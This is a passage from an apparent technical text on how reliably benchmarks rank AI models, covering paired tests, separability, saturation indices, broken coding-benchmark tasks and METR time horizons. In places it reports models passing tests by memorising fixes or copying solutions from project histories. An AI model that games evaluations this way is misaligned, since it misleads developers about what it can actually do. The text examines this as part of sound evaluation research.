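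In one case, two versions of a model were trained from the same starting point, and one scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, throughout training. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. Pairing the scores by task brought the difference to 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5. The training curves could not have shown whether the difference was reliable, because they show only how scores vary on the same 500 tasks, not how they would vary on a different 500.

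Wang's rule of thumb for leaderboards that publish one answer per question is that the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For models that solve 80% of the 500 repairs, this is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points is not statistically significant.

The error bars reported for a benchmark may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small, so the correct values would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The paper's own method checks for this by comparing two samples from the same model. If far more than 5% of such comparisons are significant at the 95% level, the error bars are too narrow.

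### Separability

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper that introduced Arena-Hard, measures how well a benchmark tells systems apart by the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. It calls this measure separability with confidence. The intervals come from bootstrapping, the resampling method described earlier for reference sets.

Separability can vary widely within one benchmark. In *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), which tests how well models reason about tables, separability was 38% on one component dataset, over 71% on another, and 79% with all the datasets combined.

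Requiring the intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference directly. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but an unpaired test finds a significant difference at 2.8. The extra strictness is useful when comparing many pairs. If 28 models were equally good, testing each of their 378 pairs at the 5% level would find about 19 differences by chance.

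*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of 28 models on Australian clinical policy, tried both approaches. The intervals separated 155 of the 378 pairs, and paired tests corrected for multiple comparisons separated 154. Among the models accessed through their developers' interfaces, neither method separated any two of the five highest-scoring, although their scores ranged from 82.2% to 92.7%. With about 137 questions and scores near 87%, two models' intervals overlap unless their scores differ by at least about 11 points.

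The choice of test made more difference in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which compares ten coding models. An unpaired test separated 20 of the 45 pairs of models, and a paired test separated 26. Correcting for the number of tests would reduce the 26 to 17, and the top two models would no longer be separated.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also warns against comparing the raw number of separated pairs across leaderboards with different numbers of models. Separability also depends on which models are included. Suppose ten strong models are indistinguishable, so separability is 0%. Adding ten very weak models creates 100 easily separated strong-weak pairs and raises separability to at least 53%, without any change to the benchmark. The paper therefore also reports how many pairs it separated among neighbours in the ranking (three of nine) and among the top five models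 (seven of ten). These counts are more useful than the overall percentage to a developer choosing between leading models.

Like the other measures of resolution, separability does not depend on whether the order is correct, so a benchmark that ranked the models in reverse order could have a separability of 100%.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

Developers often train several small models on different data and use the best-scoring data for a large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, asked which benchmarks are reliable enough for this. They define the signal as the largest score difference between any two models trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by their average:

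$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k}\lvert m_j - m_k\rvert \,/\, \bar{m}}{\mathrm{sd}(\text{last checkpoints}) \,/\, \text{their mean}}$$

If models score between 40% and 50%, and scores at the last checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio of the range between models to this noise is about 5. The noise comes from slight changes in a model from one checkpoint to the next late in training, and it isn't the same as the standard error of a benchmark average. In one run, the score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints.

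Heineman and colleagues tested the measure on models trained on 25 datasets. For each benchmark they calculated decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small models ranked in the same order as models with a billion parameters did. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio accounted for 63% of its variation between benchmarks.

A larger benchmark doesn't always have a higher ratio. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has 57 subjects. The 16 with the highest ratios together had a higher ratio than the full set, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven subjects would appear on both lists by chance. Dropping subjects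 also changes what the benchmark measures, and a developer who cares about a subject can't discard it because it is noisy.

Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure, bits per byte, had a much larger effect. Bits per byte measures how low a probability a model assigns to the correct answer, relative to the answer's length, so it can improve before the model gets any answers right. On a set of competition maths problems, the switch raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and decision accuracy from 51%, which is about chance, to 90%. The switch improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks.

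But decision accuracy is defined by comparing small and large models on the same measure, so the 90% means that bits per byte ranks the datasets consistently at both sizes. It doesn't establish that the dataset with the better bits per byte will produce the model that solves more problems.

### Plateaus and tie-breakers

Small models that fail nearly every maths problem all get about the same accuracy, and the same thing happens when a search program scores its candidates coarsely. AlphaEvolve, the system that repeatedly rewrites programs, keeps candidates with high scores and builds on them. If the score is the number of matches won, many candidates tie, and Google Cloud warns that such plateaus stall the selection of candidates to build on. Its remedy is the tie-breaker described in the first section:

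$$\text{score} = \text{wins} + w \times \text{share of points}$$

Suppose one program wins 3 matches with 90% of the possible points and another wins 4 with 30%. At $w = 0.5$ they score 3.45 and 4.15, which is the right order. At $w = 2$ they score 4.8 and 4.6, so the program with fewer wins comes first, and the search will favour programs that collect points over ones that win. The order of this pair reverses at a weight of about 1.67, but other pairs can differ more in their points, so only a weight below 1 guarantees the right order for every pair.

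A small weight on the secondary score, here points, guarantees only that it never outweighs a win. Points alone still determine the ranking of programs with equal wins, so if a program can collect points by dragging out matches it will lose, the search can still move in that direction. Google Cloud therefore also requires the secondary score to rise with the true objective.

### Language models that reuse the same few grades

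A language model asked for a grade from 1 to 5 may give nearly every decent answer a 4 or a 5. But before it writes the grade, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and these probabilities contain more information than the grade alone. Suppose it gives one answer a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4, and another answer 90% and 10%. Both answers get a 5 if it reports the most likely grade, but their expected grades are 4.55 and 4.9.

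Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, build their scores this way:

$$E_{c,k} = \sum_{g} g\,P_{c,k}(g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \operatorname{mean}_{c,k}\,E_{c,k}$$

Here $P_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability of grade $g$ under criterion $c$ in the $k$-th grading, so $E_{c,k}$ is the expected grade in one grading. The score $R$ is the average of $E_{c,k}$ over the criteria and the repeated gradings.

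They tested the method on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tied 26.7% of the pairs when it reported single grades and none when they used expected grades. Increasing the number of grade tokens in the sum from 1 to 20 raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and averaging 16 gradings instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first few gradings, because averaging reduces random variation but not bias.

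Kwok and colleagues attribute the 4.4-point accuracy gain from more grade tokens to a higher signal-to-noise ratio, but most of the gain probably has another explanation. They define the ratio as the average score gap between the successful and the failed attempt, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. It rose only from 0.775 to 0.799, which would improve accuracy by less than one point if the gaps were normally distributed.

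The paper counts a tie as a failure, so a grader can improve its accuracy by breaking ties at random. When a company doesn't disclose its model's grade probabilities, Kwok and colleagues have the model write its reasoning and Gemini grade from that. With GPT-5.5, this raised accuracy from 74.9% to 80.1% and cut the tie rate from 10.9% to zero. But breaking ties at random would have raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades to 80.4% on average, so the finer scores were no better on these pairs.

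In another example the probabilities did contain extra information. Two agents had rewritten a slow database query. One had properly checked that the new query gave the same results and the other hadn't. Gemini graded the pair 100 times with each method:

| Method | Correct order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected grade, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
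| Expected grade, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

With half credit for ties, the three methods score 56%, 69% and 77%, so the finer scores are better for a system that has to choose. But the coarse grader never chose the wrong attempt, so its 88 ties are safer than 23 wrong choices if a developer can send ties to a human or run another test. These results come from only one pair, which Kwok and colleagues chose as an illustration.

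They also used the method to pick the best of five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task, which raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. They call this a new state of the art, ahead of a system that scored 84.7%. On 89 tasks, the increase is about three more solved. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead on this benchmark needs to be about 7 points to be significant.

### Four ways to turn one judgement into a reward

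The same probabilities can be used as a training reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a small language model to write answers that a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, mistakes for its own. For each answer, the stronger model gives a probability $p$ that it wrote the answer itself.

Before the main experiments, a pilot compared four rewards based on $p$. Each version trained the same small model with GRPO for 374 updates on grade-school maths and on programming. The figures are gains in accuracy, in percentage points, on about 300 separate problems of each kind:

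| Reward | Maths | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, $\log p$ | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Probability, $p$ | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Binary verdict, 1 if $p > 0.5$ | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The first three rewards put answers in the same order, because each rises whenever $p$ rises. Any real differences between them come entirely from how far apart they space the answers. The logarithm spreads out the worst answers, so probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10 end up 2.3 units apart, but 0.90 and 0.99 only 0.1 apart. That may help a weak model, since most of its early answers are unconvincing. The binary verdict discards the spacing and much of the order, so whole groups of answers can tie and give the model nothing to learn from.

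The pilot can't establish this ranking. It used one random seed, so each reward had a single training run. The standard errors of 1.8 to 2.0 points account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between runs. In the main experiments, the standard deviation in accuracy across runs that differed only in seed was up to about 4 points, as large as the log probability's lead over the logit. On programming, the binary verdict even did better than the plain probability.

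### Whether finer is always better

The main experiments, with three seeds for each reward, are a better test. They compared the log probability with a pass/fail reward based on the correct answers. In groups of four answers, the pass/fail reward gave all four the same score 74–93% of the time, depending on the subject, while the log probability did so at most 1.1% of the time. Yet the pass/fail reward led to higher final accuracy in maths (71.9% compared with 68.8%) and programming (47.0% compared with 44.3%). The log probability was ahead by about a point each on commonsense questions and database queries. Given the variation between seeds, removing nearly all the ties brought no clear overall advantage.

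When the finer reward broke ties between programs that had all failed, it gave the higher reward to the program that passed more individual checks in 61.8% of pairs and put the other 38% in the wrong order. A tie-breaker this weak can still help training, which averages over many groups, but it is only slightly better than chance for a single choice between two programs.

Partial credit can also reverse an order that a coarser score would get right. Suppose the running example's grader awarded up to 60 points in proportion to the tests passed and up to 40 for speed, even to programs that fail some tests. A program that skips the slowest tenth of the inputs, and so runs five times as fast, would get 54 + 40 = 94 points. S4, which is correct and twice as fast, gets 75. Awarding speed points only to programs that pass every test fixes this, because an incorrect program then scores below 60.

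Extra decimal places don't help if the noise is larger than the differences they show. Google Cloud recommends multiplying very small scores up to a range such as 0 to 100, because the language model inside AlphaEvolve reads the scores and may miss the difference between 0.0000001 and 0.00000001. This makes all differences easier to notice, including those due to chance, because it enlarges the noise by the same factor.

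A developer can test whether extra precision is useful by rounding the scores on a reference set to increasingly coarse steps and recalculating pairwise accuracy each time, with half credit for ties. If removing the last digit leaves accuracy unchanged, that digit was not helping to order the solutions.

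## Saturation: when scores crowd at the ceiling

The running example's grader caps its marks for speed, so it gives 100 to both S5 and S6 however often it grades them. Adding more tasks wouldn't help either, because a system that always wrote programs like S5 and one that always wrote programs like S6 would both average 100. In training, such a ceiling can leave whole groups of outputs with equal rewards, which a later section covers.

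This grader's ceiling comes from its design and can be removed, for example by reporting the measured speed-up of every correct program instead of converting it into marks. Benchmarks that count solved tasks have a different kind of ceiling, because the score can't exceed the number of tasks. The best systems may become impossible to rank long before they reach that limit.

### Saturation and stagnation

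Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the benchmark allows. If they are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again when better ones arrive, but a saturated one has little room left to measure improvement. The definition excludes human performance because models can surpass it and still differ measurably from each other.

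*FrontierMath Tier 4* is a set of research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In an early comparison on 48 problems, GPT-5 Pro scored highest with 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The lead was not statistically significant, even though most of the problems were still unsolved.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top models cluster with an index from 0 to 1. It starts from the standard error of a model's score $s$ on $n$ questions, but replaces $n$ with a smaller effective size:

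$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

The next step divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}}$$

The index is then

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

An index below 0.01 counts as very low saturation, below 0.3 as low, below 0.7 as moderate, below 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or above as very high.

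Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%. The effective size is 20, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.93 \times 0.07}{20}} = 0.075$$

The gap of 0.02 is 0.27 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.93 (very high). If the formula uses all 400 questions, the standard error falls to 0.017, the gap becomes 1.19 standard errors and the index drops to 0.24 (low).

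Akhtar and colleagues reduce the size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full size, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and hardly ever count as saturated. When they repeated the analysis with the full size, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

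In the example, the label changes from "very high" to "low" even though the benchmark can't reliably separate the first model from the fifth under either version, since both gaps are below 1.96 standard errors. A gap of 1.96 standard errors corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so most of the "low" category consists of benchmarks that fail the paper's own test for telling models apart. One of them is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, where the top five models spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. The paper describes it as having strong discriminative power. That is fair if all 2,500 questions count, because the gap is then nearly nine standard errors, but with the effective size of 50 the gap is 1.23 standard errors.

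Using the full size everywhere would cause the opposite problem. If five equally good models had independent errors, luck alone would typically put the first about 1.6 standard errors of the difference ahead of the fifth. The index would then be about 0.07, and the benchmark would count as having low saturation even though it couldn't separate any of the models. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for sorting them into categories.

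The index can also be high when scores have stagnated well below the ceiling. On the same 400 questions, scores of 3% and 2% give an index of 0.96, higher than for 95% and 93%. The definition requires the top scores to be near the ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model always meets that condition. They acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores. In their results, LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score about 79%. Anyone who reports the index should also report the scores.

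### What sixty benchmarks show

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These figures measure how often top models' scores cluster, and some of the clusters reflect stagnation.

Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. In a regression that included other benchmark properties, age and test size had the most consistent associations with the saturation index.

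The result for test size follows partly from the index's formula. For example, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.93 with 400 questions but 0.49 with 40,000. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but this regression can't show how much of the association is due to anything other than the formula.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect even a large benefit. If hiding the data halved the share of saturated benchmarks from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

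Few benchmark papers include the statistics readers need to notice saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The noise ceiling: SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark's highest meaningful score, called its noise ceiling, is often below the highest possible score because the answer key contains errors. If 10% of the key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and a system that scores higher has matched some of the errors.

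SWE-bench Verified is built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model reads a report and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 tasks before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asks whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

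OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't request. For example, one task was based on a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three fixes even though its description covers only one.

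The 59.4% applies to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the noise ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A rise from 81% to 85% could therefore come from more memorization of these projects rather than better programming.

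The audit chose tasks that a model failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it can miss tests that are too lenient, because those rarely cause failures. The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently could include many lenient tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) also found that passing the tests doesn't mean a project would accept the code, as the next section discusses. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

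### A score above the noise ceiling: SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249 (34.1%).

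At first sight these figures are incompatible with a score of 80.3%. If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. The best model must have passed some of them:

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest broken tasks among them | 56 | 105 |
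| Broken mainly because tests were too lenient | about 30 | about 69 |

Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks whose tests are so lenient that incomplete fixes can pass. These tasks can't explain the whole excess, because even if the best model passed every one, it would still have to pass at least 26 other broken tasks by the first count or 36 by the second.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis caught models copying the correct solution from a project's history of code changes. A copied solution meets even requirements missing from the task description. A model may also guess a missing requirement from the surrounding code, or remember the fix from training. OpenAI had found some memorised solutions in SWE-Bench Pro, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. The published figures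 don't show how much copying, guessing and memorisation each contributed to the 80.3%.

The estimate of broken tasks is uncertain as well. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any faults in them would raise the total. OpenAI also isn't a neutral auditor, because it competes on the benchmark with its own models.

Strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, so a benchmark with both can have an unremarkable average and still misrank systems. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but 64 to 84 on the index's other benchmarks. After the switch, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

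### Possible mastery: FrontierMath Tier 4

Saturation can also mean that models have learned to do what the benchmark tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a plausible case, at least since it was repaired. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had been impossible to get right under the old grader, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. Top models' scores could have levelled off there even if the models were still improving.

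On the corrected set of 43 problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, as QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

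Leaked answers are a less likely explanation here than for the coding benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not significant, and leakage would produce the opposite pattern. This check concerns an older model, but systems have since solved every problem in the corrected tier, and OpenAI's access can't explain their success on the withheld ones.

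Systems have solved every problem at least once, but this doesn't mean that one system solves them all reliably. The grader checks only the final answer, which the model submits as a short Python function, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning gets full credit. Full marks are therefore stronger evidence that a model can find definite answers to hard problems than that it can write proofs or choose what to work on.

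The tier was also too small from the start to rank close competitors. Two of the 43 problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. With 41 problems, an unpaired comparison of scores near 88% and 75% has a 95% margin of about 17 points, so even a 13-point lead isn't significant. A paired comparison wouldn't have made it significant either. The lead is about five problems, and even if Claude Fable 5 had solved everything GPT-5.5 solved plus five more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance 6% of the time.

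### Running out of hard tasks: METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. The method needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails.

In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Many shorter tasks showed that the model was at least fairly capable, but only failures on long tasks could show where its ability ended. METR had few long tasks, and the model completed some of them. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in AI progress was real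 or a statistical artefact.

METR had already recognised this problem with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR doubted that the upper limit reflected the model's actual ability and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks.

Another symptom is that the assumptions in the statistical method start to affect the result, because the data no longer determine it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to METR's curve fitting that lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

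METR published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) in November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the added tasks are estimates, so any error in them carries over into the time horizon.

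In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Scores on this task have plenty of room to rise, but a count of useful evaluations can't rank models that all score zero.

### Where a benchmark stops being informative

Item response theory, which test designers developed for educational exams, can show a benchmark losing its power at the top before the scores reach 100%. It gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each task $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. In a common version, the chance of success is

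$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

The discrimination $a_i$ measures how sharply the chance of solving a task rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer estimates all these values together from a table of which systems solved which tasks.

The information that the benchmark provides about a system of ability $\theta$, and the approximate standard error of its estimated ability, are

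$$I(\theta) = \sum_i a_i^2\,P_i(1 - P_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad SE(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}$$

A task contributes most when the system has an even chance of solving it. If the system is almost certain to succeed, success tells the developer almost nothing. For 100 equally hard tasks with a discrimination of 1:

| Chance of success per task | Information | Standard error of ability | Tasks needed to match 100 tasks at 50% |
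|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

Adding more tasks of the same difficulty is an inefficient way to fix a saturated benchmark, because a hundred harder tasks would give the same resolution as 2,525 easy ones.

The standard error of a score shrinks as scores approach 100%, which makes the scores look more precise, but the gaps between systems shrink faster. An increase in ability from 0 to 1 raises the expected score on tasks of difficulty 0 from 50% to 73%, while an increase from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95.3% to 98.2%. With 100 tasks, the first gap is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and the second is only about 1.2 times.

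To check for saturation, a developer plots $I(\theta)$ against ability and marks the best systems on the plot. If the curve is low where they lie, the benchmark can't measure them well. Low information means the tasks are too easy if the systems lie to the right of the curve's peak, and too hard if they lie to the left. The plot therefore distinguishes scores near 95% from scores near 3%, which have almost the same saturation index.

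Results for individual tasks can also explain a cluster in the middle of the scale, which average scores alone cannot. Suppose five systems all score 79% on 1,000 tasks. If each system has a 79% chance of solving each task, the tasks are informative and the systems are about equally good. If instead all five always solve the same 790 tasks and always fail the same 210, the benchmark provides almost no information about the systems, and someone should inspect the 210 failed tasks. They may be broken, in which case 79% is the noise ceiling, or they may be very hard.

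Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that scores may also cluster below 100% because a prompt may not contain enough information to determine the desired answer. For instance, what makes a good story depends on the reader's taste. No model can then be perfectly reliable, however large. In support, he applies the saturation index to different kinds of benchmark and finds that saturated maths benchmarks have nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks level off well below the maximum. This fits his theory, but inconsistent graders or models with similar weaknesses could produce the same pattern.

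METR's method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is closely related to item response theory. For each model, METR fits a similar curve that predicts success on a task from the time a human expert needs to complete it. Because METR measures difficulty by human time instead of estimating it from the models' results, the scale doesn't depend on which models it has tested. However, a task that takes people a long time isn't always hard for a model.

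The full method needs results from many systems. Results from five leading models aren't enough to reliably estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each of 500 tasks. The usual version also assumes a single underlying ability, and a model that has memorised some hard tasks violates that assumption. With little data, a developer can instead count the tasks on which the leading systems get different results. If they differ on only six of the 500, those six determine the ranking.

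### Harder tasks, repairs, new measures and retirement

Adding difficult tasks helps when a benchmark runs out of them, but the improvement may not last. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, the interval that reached 66 hours was for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month.

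New tasks can also be too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contains 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The benchmark therefore has no answer key that could contain errors, and no existing solutions that could leak. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), which isn't significantly better than solving none. The benchmark has plenty of room for future systems, but comparing current ones also requires tasks of intermediate difficulty.

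Faulty tests should be repaired, and sometimes this requires no new runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could re-grade the models' existing answers. If the problem itself is wrong, the models have to try the corrected version. Without such a rerun, scores from before and after a repair aren't comparable, so the rise from 13% on the old Tier 4 to 88% on the new one reflects both better models and a better test.

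Some faults are in the software around the tasks. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it removes all code changes made after the bug report, so a model can't look up the later fix. It also blocks internet access.

A different measure can show differences that a pass mark hides. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, which compares what an AI agent and a person would each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The agent is usually cheaper at small budgets and the person at large ones, and the horizon is the budget at which they cost the same. This measure can also show when one agent reaches the same result as another for less money.

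METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that people spent roughly $2,500 for each further 1% gain. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The estimates depend heavily on the figure for human cost, which METR based on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimate. They also come from a single task that experts had already optimised heavily.

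If none of these remedies is practical, the developer should stop using the benchmark to compare leading systems. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a revision or retirement. A retired benchmark can still show whether a new version of a model has lost an ability the old one had, and it may still distinguish between smaller models. Its replacement needs an audit before anyone relies on it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in the announcement that retired SWE-bench Verified, and later found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

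## Agreement with expert judgement: what to measure and at which level

A benchmark that has sound tests and is far from saturated can still reward work that an expert would reject. Developers can check for this by comparing the grader's scores with experts' judgements of the same work. A grader can agree with an expert about which of two solutions is better but disagree about how good each one is, so a figure for "agreement" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which statistic was used.

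| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Do the grader and the expert put the work in the same order? | Rank correlation |
| How far is the score from the expert's grade? | Mean absolute error |
| Do their verdicts match more often than chance would produce? | Cohen's kappa |
| Could the grader take the place of one of the experts? | Intraclass correlation |

### Order and level

Kendall's tau-b, the rank correlation introduced earlier, counts pairs. Spearman's $\rho$, another common rank correlation, replaces each score with its rank and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. Neither changes if a grader adds 20 points to every score, so neither can detect that a grader is too generous.

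The mean absolute error (MAE) can. If $s_i$ is the score of solution $i$ and $q_i$ the expert's grade on the same scale, then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert s_i - q_i \rvert$$

Dividing the grader's scores in the running example by 20 puts them on the expert's scale from 0 to 5. The seven errors add up to 8 grades. S7, the program with memorised answers, contributes 4.5 of them. The MAE is 8/7, or 1.14 grades. The bias (the average signed error) is also 1.14, because the grader never scores a solution below the expert's grade.

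An MAE is hard to interpret without a baseline. A grader that gave all seven solutions a 2 without reading them would have an MAE of 1.57, so 1.14 is only a modest improvement.

### Verdicts beyond chance

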